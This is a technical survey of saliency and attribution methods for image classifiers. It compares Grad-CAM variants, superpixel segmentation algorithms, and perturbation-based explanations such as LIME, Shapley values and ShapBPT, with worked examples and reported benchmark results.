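Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map, up to a constant factor, whenever the gradient is the same at every position of each feature map. This holds at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The choice between them matters for VGG-16, for networks that feed the unpooled feature maps to a linear layer, and for maps taken from earlier layers.

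Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network with one linear layer after its last feature maps, because its products of gradients and activations are the terms that the layer adds up to get the logit. The guarantee covers cells of the feature map but not the pixels beneath them, because each cell responds to a much larger window of the image. The guarantee also doesn't apply to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In those networks, HiResCAM is gradient times input with the feature maps as the input, and it can suffer from the same saturation.

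They then compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, using a ResNet and a DenseNet modified so that the two methods would produce different maps. Grad-CAM matched the outlines slightly better than HiResCAM, with a mean intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. For most classes, online workers also judged the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Because HiResCAM is exact for both networks, the extra area covered by the Grad-CAM maps made them more plausible but less faithful.

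In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that part of the image could not affect its output. They permanently set to zero the weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. The windows of the upper rows reach far down the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

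Taimeskhanov and colleagues then gave the model pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the masked lower rows. They report that Grad-CAM and related methods marked much of the masked area. Grad-CAM gives a feature that matters in the upper rows a positive weight and applies the same weight in the masked rows. HiResCAM would give exactly zero in the masked rows, because all gradients there are zero.

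They also prove that, for an untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in the unseen half is positive wherever the filters respond. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because with random weights the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and cutting off the negative values makes the average positive.

### Grad-CAM++ and finer maps

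*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addressed a different weakness, which is that Grad-CAM can underweight smaller instances when an object appears several times in an image. Suppose three feature maps of 80 positions each respond to different instances of an object, with 15, 4 and 2 active positions. If the gradient is 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller instances almost disappear. Grad-CAM++ aims to show all instances equally by discarding negative gradients and taking a weighted sum of the rest.

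To compare the methods, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens low-ranked areas, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, the average drop was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. This test favours maps that cover more of the picture, since a uniformly bright map would cause no drop. The researchers also asked 13 people which map better described the object in 250 pictures. Grad-CAM++ got about 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%, and the remaining votes rated the two maps the same.

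Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, attributed most of the gain from Grad-CAM++ to its discarding of negative gradients. They found that the extra coefficients in its formula were nearly constant in VGG-16. For one sample image, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Rescaling the map removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with only positive gradients. Across 4,219 photographs, the network's output for the darkened picture was 1.27 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.25 times as high with the positive-gradient version of Grad-CAM (geometric means, with gradients taken from the softmax probability). With gradients of the logit, the ratios were 1.24 and 1.16. They also found that the Grad-CAM++ formula occasionally divides by almost zero, which produced coefficients above a million in magnitude.

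Keeping only positive gradients doesn't fix the two-position example. The weight becomes 1 and the map becomes (3, 1), so the harmful second position still has a third of the first one's value. Any method that uses one positive weight per feature map gives the same ratio.

Other variants change the weights or the grid:

- *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the picture and uses them in the Grad-CAM++ formula.
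- Score-CAM uses no gradients. It turns each feature map into a mask, applies the mask to the photograph and takes the resulting class score as the feature map's weight. This needs a forward pass for every feature map, of which VGG-16 has 512 in its last convolutional layer.
- LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, and by zero otherwise. In the example it gives (6, 0). It can also combine late layers with earlier ones, whose grids are finer.

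An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps distinguished classes much less well at shallower layers of a ResNet.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

In a vision transformer, patch tokens can take the place of convolutional feature maps. The user arranges the tokens in a grid according to the positions of their patches, so that the first number of every token forms one map, the second number another, and so on. The Grad-CAM formula then applies unchanged. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the grid has 16 by 16 cells.

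The choice of layer matters in the many vision transformers that classify the picture from one extra token, the class token. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The user has to take the patch tokens from before that layer. By then, attention may already have moved information between distant patches, so a bright cell doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence lies in that patch.

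Averaging gradients is also risky here, because attention treats tokens differently and their gradients vary across the grid. HiResCAM keeps those differences, but its guarantee no longer holds because the later layers are not linear. If a transformer instead averages its final patch tokens and applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree again at those tokens.

CLIP-type models turn a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They have no fixed set of classes, so the similarity between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a husky" replaces the logit in step 2. CLIP's convolutional versions are based on ResNets but end in an attention layer rather than global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can disagree.

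Recent work on these models has also used methods other than gradients. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the PhaseWin region search in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* and tested it on a CLIP transformer, a convolutional CLIP model and an ordinary ResNet-101. They divided each picture into 64 regions and included Grad-ECLIP, a 2024 gradient method for CLIP, among the baselines. They claim the best insertion and deletion results so far among methods that rank all the regions. As with PhaseWin, a lead on the insertion score follows partly from how the search works.

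The search also takes far more computation than Grad-CAM, which needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. A plain greedy search over 64 regions can need 2,080 forward passes (64 + 63 + … + 1), and PhaseWin was designed to reduce that number.

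## How an image is divided into superpixels

Superpixel algorithms fit the borders of pixel groups to each image, while Grad-CAM groups pixels by a grid with the same borders in every image. Gong and colleagues list four standard superpixel algorithms: SLIC, Felzenszwalb's graph method, Quickshift and Compact Watershed. All four use only the image, so they produce the same segments for any classifier.

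### SLIC

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, adapted k-means to pictures. K-means is a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. In SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), the points are pixels, each with three colour values and two position values. For a picture of $N$ pixels and a requested number of segments $k$, the algorithm works as follows:

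1. Place $k$ centres on a regular grid, $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ pixels apart. Shift each one to the flattest spot among its immediate neighbours, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, considering only centres whose surrounding window of $2S$ by $2S$ pixels contains it.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times, then attach stray pixels to a nearby segment.

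The parameter $k$ sets the segment size. For a 224-by-224-pixel image with $k = 49$, SLIC's initial spacing $S$ is 32 pixels, the same as that of Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 grid on ResNet-50. SLIC then adjusts the segment borders.

The distance in step 2 combines the colour difference $d_c$ with the spatial distance $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

A larger compactness $m$ gives position more weight relative to colour. Suppose a pixel on a husky's ear lies 24 pixels from a centre on the dog, with a colour difference of 5, and 12 pixels from a centre in the snow, with a colour difference of 12. With $S = 32$ and the default $m = 10$, the combined distances are 9.0 and 12.6, so the pixel is assigned to the centre on the dog. With $m = 40$, they are 30.4 and 19.2, so it is assigned to the centre in the snow.

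A high compactness setting produces regular segments that cut across object borders. Where an image has little contrast, pixel position determines the segments at any compactness setting, and the starting grid remains visible. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows a photograph of a ship in which SLIC divides the water into grid-like pieces.

### Felzenszwalb's graph method

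This method treats the picture as a graph. Each pixel is a node, and an edge between two neighbouring pixels has their colour difference as its weight. At the start, every pixel is its own region. The algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest weight to the largest and, whenever an edge connects two different regions $X$ and $Y$, merges them if

$$\mathrm{Diff}(X, Y) \le \min\left(\mathrm{Int}(X) + \frac{k}{|X|},\; \mathrm{Int}(Y) + \frac{k}{|Y|}\right)$$

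$\mathrm{Diff}$ is the smallest weight of any edge between the two regions, and $|X|$ is the number of pixels in $X$. $\mathrm{Int}(X)$ measures the variation inside $X$ as the largest weight in the region's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all its pixels.

Here $k$ is a tolerance, not the number of segments. With $k = 100$, two patches of 20 pixels, each with an internal difference of 3, merge if the difference across their border is at most 3 + 100/20 = 8. For two patches of 1,000 pixels with the same internal difference, the limit is 3.1. If the difference across the border is 6, the small patches therefore merge and the large ones stay separate.

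Raising $k$ gives fewer and larger segments, but it controls their size only indirectly. According to the documentation of skimage's *felzenszwalb*, a Python implementation that calls the parameter "scale", segment size can vary greatly with local contrast. The method's main weakness is usually that its segments are very irregular in size and shape. In a photograph of a car, Boubekki and colleagues found that it used many segments for the background and for details such as the door handle. It can also join an object to its surroundings through a single low-contrast gap, because $\mathrm{Diff}$ depends only on the weakest point of a border.

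### Quickshift

Vedaldi and Soatto (2008), in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*, introduced an algorithm that follows the density of pixels in a space of colour and position. It has three steps:

1. For each pixel, compute a density, which is high if many other pixels are close to it in both colour and position. A Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$ determines what counts as close.
2. Link each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density.
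3. Cut all links longer than a maximum distance. Each group of pixels that remain linked is a segment.

Density is usually high inside an evenly coloured patch and low near its edge, so the links lead inwards to a peak. In VLFeat, a computer vision library, the two parameters are called the kernel size and the maximum gap. Both affect segment size indirectly. If the next denser pixel is 5 units from a peak, a maximum gap of 3 makes the peak the centre of its own segment, while a maximum gap of 10 merges that segment with its neighbour.

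The typical errors are splitting an object into fragments when the limit is too small and merging it with its surroundings when the limit is too large. Flat areas are also difficult because all their pixels have nearly the same density, so slight noise can determine where the peaks lie.

### Compact Watershed

The watershed algorithm treats a picture as a landscape in which the height at each pixel is the strength of the local change in brightness, so edges form ridges. Flooding starts from chosen pixels, called markers. The algorithm queues the neighbours of the flooded areas, then repeatedly takes the lowest pixel from the queue, adds it to the adjacent basin and queues its neighbours. Basins grow until they meet, usually along the ridges.

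Achanta and colleagues describe plain watershed segments as highly irregular and poorly aligned with object borders. The compact version also uses a pixel's distance from the marker and the difference between their grey values, which keeps the segments rounder and more equal in size. Each marker produces one segment, so the number of markers sets the average segment size. Compact watershed also cuts large or uneven objects into small, even pieces, a weakness that Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) note in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*.

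### How closely the borders follow objects

Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with older algorithms on the Berkeley dataset, 300 photographs in which people had outlined the regions. They measured boundary recall, which is the share of the human-drawn edges that lie within two pixels of a superpixel border. They also measured under-segmentation error, which is how far superpixels extend past the borders of the human-drawn regions, so lower is better. The comparison did not include Compact Watershed, which came later.

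| Algorithm | Boundary recall | Under-segmentation error | Time for a 320-by-240 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | 0.84 | 0.23 | 1.08 s, including parameter search |
| SLIC | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.36 s |
| Quickshift | 0.79 | 0.20 | 4.66 s |

The differences in fit are small, and the two measures rank the algorithms differently. Extra border pixels can also raise recall, since a segmentation with borders everywhere would miss no edge. *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025) criticises the common practice of reporting recall without precision, the share of superpixel borders that match a real edge. The scores in the table are for about 500 superpixels per picture. Explanation methods often use far fewer (Akter and colleagues used 70 for brain scans), and larger segments tend to follow an outline less closely.

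### What one score per segment assumes

An explanation based on superpixels gives every pixel in a segment the same score. This assumes that nearby pixels of similar colour play the same role for the classifier. Gong and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because the pixels in a superpixel often belong to the same object. But parts of one object can play different roles. A classifier of dog breeds may rely on the ears and ignore the flank, even if both have the same fur.

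Grouping pixels by colour can also join things that should be separate. Suppose a segment contains 600 pixels of snow and 400 pixels of a husky's white chest. If the snow adds 0.6 to the "wolf" logit and the chest subtracts 0.4, the segment's total is 0.2. A viewer would conclude that the whole area was weak evidence for "wolf", even though the snow was stronger evidence for it and the chest was evidence against it.

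Fine texture causes a different problem. A classifier may recognise a zebra by its alternating dark and light stripes. If each segment follows a single stripe, no segment contains this pattern, and the classifier may still recognise the zebra from the remaining stripes when one is blanked. Algorithms that compare the colours of individual pixels also tend to draw borders inside a strong texture and miss the border between two textures of similar average colour, such as those of a patterned moth and the bark it rests on.

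A shadow across a car has the reverse effect, splitting one object into a light segment and a dark one. If either half alone is enough for the classifier to output "car", removing one at a time gives both halves low scores. The same happens with the cat's two ears, but here the segmentation created the two parts.

### Four algorithms on malaria images

LIME estimates a weight for each superpixel by removing superpixels and observing the classifier's output, and by default it uses Quickshift to divide the image. Schallner and colleagues tested how much the choice of algorithm affects LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 on a balanced dataset to recognise malaria-infected cells in images of blood smears, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images.

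They then selected 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of malaria. The network classified 85 of them correctly. For these, they compared the superpixel with the highest LIME weight to an area that people had marked as most relevant to the decision. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, also called intersection over union.

| Algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
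|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With its default settings, Quickshift agreed least with the marked areas, while Compact Watershed agreed most. However, Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other algorithms to maximise this overlap. Tuning Quickshift too closed about 80% of its gap to Compact Watershed and moved it ahead of Felzenszwalb. At least for these images, the default settings explained more of the gap than the algorithm itself.

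The overlaps for SLIC and Compact Watershed are surprisingly high. At an overlap of 0.98, a segment and a hand-marked spot of 100 pixels could differ by only about two pixels. Schallner and colleagues don't explain how such a close match was possible. If they also counted the background outside both areas as matching, small segments would score well almost automatically.

The malaria task also suits algorithms that produce compact segments, because the sign of infection is a small spot. Schallner and colleagues think Felzenszwalb might do best on features that vary widely in size, and they advise choosing the algorithm for each application. They abandoned a planned second test on stressed tobacco plants because the classifier reached only 50% test accuracy. The malaria result also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

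### Clustering the classifier's own activations

Boubekki and colleagues object that ordinary superpixels may ignore what the classifier itself distinguishes. Their alternative, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), groups positions where the network's activations are similar:

1. Run the picture through the classifier and store the feature maps from several layers.
2. Enlarge all the feature maps to a common size by bicubic interpolation, so that each position has one list of activations per layer.
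3. Divide each list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. Then divide it by one plus the number of feature maps in that layer.
4. Join the lists from all layers at each position into one long list.
5. Run k-means on these long lists, with a chosen number of clusters $K$.

The second division in step 3 reduces the weight of deep layers, which have more feature maps. In ResNet-18, a layer with 128 maps contributes lists of length 1/129 and a layer with 512 maps contributes lists of length 1/513. K-means adds up squared differences, so the same relative change counts about 16 times as much in the shallower layer. Boubekki and colleagues got less meaningful segments from ResNets without steps of this kind, but VGG-16 gave good segments even without them.

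K-means does not take position as an input, so one cluster can appear in several places, and each connected piece is a superpixel. For example, a monkey's white tail and the white fur on its back belong to one cluster but form separate superpixels. The user controls the superpixels by choosing $K$ and the layers. Shallow layers give borders that follow edges in the picture, while deeper layers give simpler and more abstract shapes.

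Boubekki and colleagues also clustered the activations from all training pictures of birds together. One of the ten clusters contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, and in one picture a watermark. Grouping by colour would be very unlikely to put these together. Such a cluster can reveal a suspicious cue, but similar activations alone don't show that the classifier used the watermark to recognise birds.

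The best-known example from Boubekki and colleagues has the same limitation. It comes from STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, none of which is "person". In a photograph of a car with a person, NAS on ResNet-18 put the person in the same segment as the wheels. Boubekki and colleagues find this reassuring because they take it to mean that the model does not treat her as relevant to the label "car".

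The result depends on the settings, though. That segmentation used the last three of five layers and $K = 5$. She gets her own segment with the same layers at $K = 10$, or at $K = 5$ if the shallowest layer is included. Boubekki and colleagues infer that the network ranks her below the wheels, but NAS never uses the class logit, so it measures how distinct her activations are, not how much they affect the label. If the classifier relied on people standing beside cars, a shared segment would hide this, because her contribution would appear as part of the wheels' contribution.

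K-means adds more variation because its result depends on random starting centres. Boubekki and colleagues show two different segmentations of the car photograph made with identical settings, and attribute the difference to the starting centres. When they overlaid ten runs, the borders varied around a recognisable average. Fixing the random seed would make a segmentation repeatable, but no more representative than the other runs. Hierarchical clustering, which merges similar positions step by step, avoids the random start. It also keeps the segments nested, so a larger $K$ only subdivides existing ones. Because it takes a lot of computation, Boubekki and colleagues recommend it only for analysing single images.

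The segments also change with the network. On the monkey photograph, NAS split the animal into six pieces with ResNet-50 and three with VGG-16. Someone comparing NAS explanations of two classifiers therefore can't tell from the maps alone whether the attributions differ or only the segments do. In localisation tests, averaging saliency maps over NAS segments helped mainly on the strictest criterion.

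### Segments from Segment Anything

Segment Anything is a large pretrained model from 2023 that outlines objects of almost any kind, given prompts such as points in the picture. Its outlines, called masks, could solve the problem of the husky's white chest, because they depend on more than colour. But they can't serve directly as superpixels. Walther and colleagues point out that the masks often overlap and leave parts of the picture uncovered, whereas every pixel must belong to exactly one superpixel.

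SPAM (SuperPixel Anything Model) first turns the masks into non-overlapping regions. It drops very small masks, cuts smaller objects out of the larger ones they overlap, and treats large uncovered areas as background objects. Thin strips between objects stay unassigned for now.

SPAM then divides each object into a number of superpixels proportional to its area. If a dog fills 20% of the picture and the user asks for 250 superpixels, the dog gets 50. The clustering resembles SLIC, with extra features from a small network trained on 200 photographs that people had segmented. Pixels in the thin strips may join any nearby superpixel, but all other pixels may join only superpixels in their own object, so superpixels can't cross the border of a mask.

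Walther and colleagues claim that SPAM has the best accuracy of the methods they compared on three datasets, and that its superpixels have more regular shapes than those of other deep learning methods. Their accuracy measure assigns each superpixel to the human-drawn object it overlaps most, then measures the share of pixels assigned correctly. The segment with 600 pixels of snow and 400 of fur would score 0.6. They also report that SPAM can perform poorly with low contrast, very small objects and ambiguous borders, and that it is sensitive to the quality of the masks. SPAM takes under 0.2 seconds per picture, plus about 2 seconds for Segment Anything at the setting they used.

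These tests evaluate segmentation, so they don't show that explanations built on SPAM would be more faithful. Object-shaped segments may even make a map look more accurate than it is, since every highlighted area will have a sensible outline whether or not its score is right.

SPAM's optional attention mode would add a further bias. It uses a second pretrained network to find the objects of interest and gives them more superpixels. With the factor of 2.5 that Walther and colleagues use in an example, the dog would get 125 of the 250 superpixels instead of 50, and the background would get 125 instead of 200. That may help someone annotating dogs, but for a classifier that relies on snow, it would make the map coarser in the region the classifier uses.

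## Removing superpixels to measure their effect

The most direct way to score a superpixel is to remove it from the image and see how the classifier's output changes. This doesn't require gradients, so it works on any classifier that returns a score, including one that runs on someone else's server. Removing one superpixel at a time fails when two provide the same evidence, such as a cat's two ears, because removing either one alone may barely change the score. LIME therefore removes many superpixels at once, in random combinations.

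### LIME step by step

1. Divide the picture into $d$ superpixels.
2. Draw a random list $z$ of $d$ ones and zeros. Each superpixel usually has an even chance of staying (1) or going (0).
3. Fill the removed superpixels with a reference colour, often black or the picture's average colour.
4. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the probability $p$ of the class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often about 1,000 times, and give each sample a weight $\pi(z)$ that is larger the closer the sample is to the original.
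6. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$ by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \, \big(g(z) - p\big)^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution of superpixel $i$. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) describes the standard implementation. A sample with $m$ removed superpixels has the weight $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $m$ increases.

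The weighting is meant to make the explanation local, but it can only be applied to the samples that were randomly drawn. With 100 superpixels, each removed with probability 1/2, a typical sample is missing about half of the picture. The probability that a sample is missing ten superpixels or fewer is below one in $10^{16}$. LIME's explanation therefore describes how the classifier responds to pictures with large parts missing, which may differ from how it responds to the photograph.

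### Two superpixels that act together

Two superpixels, A and B, give four possible samples. If all four have equal weight, each coefficient is the average output with the superpixel visible minus the average output with it removed. The table shows three invented classifiers.

| Visible | Separate effects | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
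| B only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Coefficient of A** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Coefficient of B** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Error on each sample** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the first classifier, A's coefficient is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6, and the linear model reproduces all four outputs exactly. The second classifier responds only when A and B are both visible. The best linear model for it predicts 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. Each prediction is off by 0.2, and the last is a negative probability.

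The third classifier needs only one of the two, yet its coefficients are the same as the second's. Someone looking at the map can't tell whether the network needs both ears or only one. Reporting how well the linear model fits would at least give a warning. The usual measure, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. It is 1 for the first classifier and 0.67 for the other two.

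### Shapley values on regions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to images, they treat the superpixels as the team and the classifier's output as the winnings. Suppose the superpixels return to an empty picture one by one. Each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the set $S$ visible, the value of superpixel $i$ is

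$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{d \binom{d-1}{|S|}} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Shapley values satisfy completeness, with the fully filled-in picture as the baseline, but LIME's coefficients may not. If a classifier outputs 0.9 when three superpixels are all visible and 0.1 otherwise, LIME with equal weights gives each superpixel 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.267 each and add up to 0.8, the full difference between the two outputs. But Shapley values, like LIME's coefficients, don't show how the superpixels interact, since the two methods give the same values for the three classifiers in the table.

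Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of superpixels. Fifty superpixels have about $10^{15}$ subsets, and evaluating them all at 1,000 pictures per second would take about 36,000 years. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model to a random sample of subsets, much as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

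Another approach arranges the regions in a tree. The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a widely used software package, cuts the picture into two rectangles, cuts each of those in two, and so on. It calculates Owen values, a variant of Shapley values in which distant parts of the picture appear or disappear only as whole blocks. With four regions, two in each half, it tests 12 of the 16 subsets and skips those that keep exactly one region from each half. For 16 regions, a full tree takes 170 classifier runs beyond those for the complete and the empty picture, compared with 65,536 for all subsets. The number of runs still roughly quadruples with each added level, so a tree with 1,024 regions would take about 700,000.

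### ShapBPT follows the content of the picture

A tree of rectangles may need many cuts to isolate an object with an irregular outline. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper at the AAAI conference, replace it with a binary partition tree, which they build from the bottom up. Each pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

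$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region and the first term adds up the squared ranges of red, green and blue. Merging continues until a single region covers the whole picture. The explanation then works downwards. It splits the region with the largest total attribution, at a cost of two classifier runs, and continues until it has used up a fixed budget. Unlike LIME, it can therefore refine a region that turns out to matter.

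Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with rectangles, LIME and several gradient methods on seven tasks, and report that it did best overall on insertion, deletion and localisation. For ResNet-50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, rectangles scored slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion, and only Grad-CAM came close to ShapBPT on localisation. One of the seven tasks used an artificial model whose correct map is known, because its output was the visible share of the object's pixels. ShapBPT beat rectangles at every budget on this task, but the task suits ShapBPT because the evidence ends exactly at the object's outline and ShapBPT follows outlines.

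Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four pictures by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangles in 6%. Only ShapBPT's lead over rectangles was clearly significant (p = 0.00008). The p-values against Grad-CAM and LIME were 0.079 and 0.092. The students preferred crisp maps with little noise, so the study measures plausibility.

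### Segments from a foundation model

DSEG-LIME, the method of Knab and colleagues, keeps LIME's sampling and linear model but usually takes its segments from Segment Anything, the pretrained model behind SPAM. It turns the overlapping masks into an explanation in four steps:

1. Drop masks smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange the rest in a tree, with a mask that lies mostly inside another as its child. A door becomes a child of the car.
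3. Use the top level of the tree as superpixels, and attach uncovered pixels to the nearest one.
4. Run LIME. If the user wants more detail, replace the highest-scoring segments with their children and run it again.

Knab and colleagues report that, for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, DSEG-LIME does better than LIME with conventional segmentations on several measures and gives explanations that match human concepts more closely. They acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. Rashid and colleagues also tried Segment Anything with LIME and found it better than Quickshift but much slower. With DSEG-LIME, a user who sees a single score for a whole car can still miss that the classifier relies on the door, unless they ask for the second round.

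### Searching for the regions that matter most

PhaseWin is one example of region-subset search, which adds regions one by one to restore the output. A greedy version tries each region alone, keeps the best, then tries each remaining region alongside those already kept, and repeats. It ranks regions by the order in which it selects them. This search needs no linear model, but it can choose the wrong region first when regions act together. If superpixels A and B are both needed to raise the output and a third, C, is irrelevant, each gives 0.1 alone, and the search may well put C first.

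Chen and colleagues introduced LIMA, a search method of this kind, in 2025. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tested LIMA on up to 1,000 ImageNet photographs as part of an evaluation of their own method. The table below shows the results for ResNet-50. Its last column is the rank correlation between the attribution of randomly chosen patches and the drop in score when those patches are removed.

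| Method | Classifier runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0 | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 |
| Partition Explainer | 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 |
| ShapBPT | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.435 |
| LIMA | 1,766 | 0.141 | 0.675 | 0.256 |

LIMA did worse than LIME on all three measures here, despite using more runs. This is surprising because PhaseWin did well on insertion in its developers' tests. The settings may matter a lot. ShapBPT also did worse than the Partition Explainer, whose rectangles it was meant to improve on. But the Partition Explainer had five times as many runs and filled removed areas with a blurred copy of the picture, so the two methods differed in more than their trees.

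### What to put in the gap

Like a baseline, the colour that replaces a removed region can hide the effect of regions already close to that colour. Painting a patch of snow white, for example, barely changes it. Painting it black removes the snow but also adds a dark shape with sharp edges that was never in the training photographs. The change in output then combines the effect of losing the snow with the effect of adding the shape.

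Danese and colleagues use a milder fill, replacing removed pixels with the average colour of their cell in a 16-by-16 grid. This keeps the broad colours and removes fine detail. On 244 photographs, they replaced single patches of 14 by 14 pixels and measured the share of background patches that affected ResNet-50's logit more than the median patch on the object. This share was 22.4% with plain grey, 18.5% with a blur of matching strength and 16.2% with cell averages. The extra background patches under grey may be artefacts of the fill, although a network that uses the background would also produce some.

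A map's test score also depends on both the fill used to make the map and the fill used to test it. On photographs of industrial defects, filling with cell averages put 67% of the positive attribution inside the box around the defect, against 58% for grey. The deletion score favoured grey instead, at 0.743 against 0.785 for cell averages. However, the deletion test filled removed pixels with grey, which may have favoured maps made with the same fill.

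Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with content that fits the surroundings. The result looks natural, but the model may restore the evidence that was removed. It fills a hole in a snowfield with more snow, and it may give a new muzzle to a husky missing only its muzzle. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the region scores near zero. Inpainting therefore measures what a region adds beyond what its surroundings suggest. It also requires running a second network for every sample.

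### Random samples and scanned documents

Two runs of LIME on the same picture give different coefficients because they draw different random samples. Suppose the linear model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and all samples have equal weight. With $N$ samples, the random error of each coefficient is about $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.006 for 1,000 samples. If ten superpixels share a total effect of 0.8, the average coefficient is 0.08, which is much larger than the error. If 100 superpixels share it, the average is only 0.008, so the ranking is largely chance. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Knab and colleagues warn that two runs can produce contradictory explanations, and list several variants of LIME that aim to prevent this with better sampling or prior knowledge.

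In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much this instability depends on the segmentation. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They segmented the documents using Quickshift, SLIC, regular grids, and boxes around text found by a text-recognition program. They filled removed regions with black and varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000. They measured consistency as the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same document.

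| Segmentation | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30-by-10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

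Consistency fell with more regions, as the calculation above suggests. A fine grid around the text boxes was less stable than SLIC, so fitting the regions to the document's layout did not make up for having too many of them.

Quickshift oddly has a good deletion score but a terrible insertion score, probably because the network gave the class a low probability for almost any page with black fragments on it, regardless of which fragments were black. If so, a low deletion score is weak evidence of the map's quality, and LIME has few informative samples to learn from.

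Text boxes alone scored best on both tests, but the comparison may not be quite fair. If only the boxes can turn black, the insertion test starts from a page whose margins and layout are still visible, whereas with grids it starts from a completely black page. Adding the background as a single removable region lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. $R^2$ stayed about the same and consistency fell only a little, so a stable map with a good linear fit can evidently still rank the regions badly.

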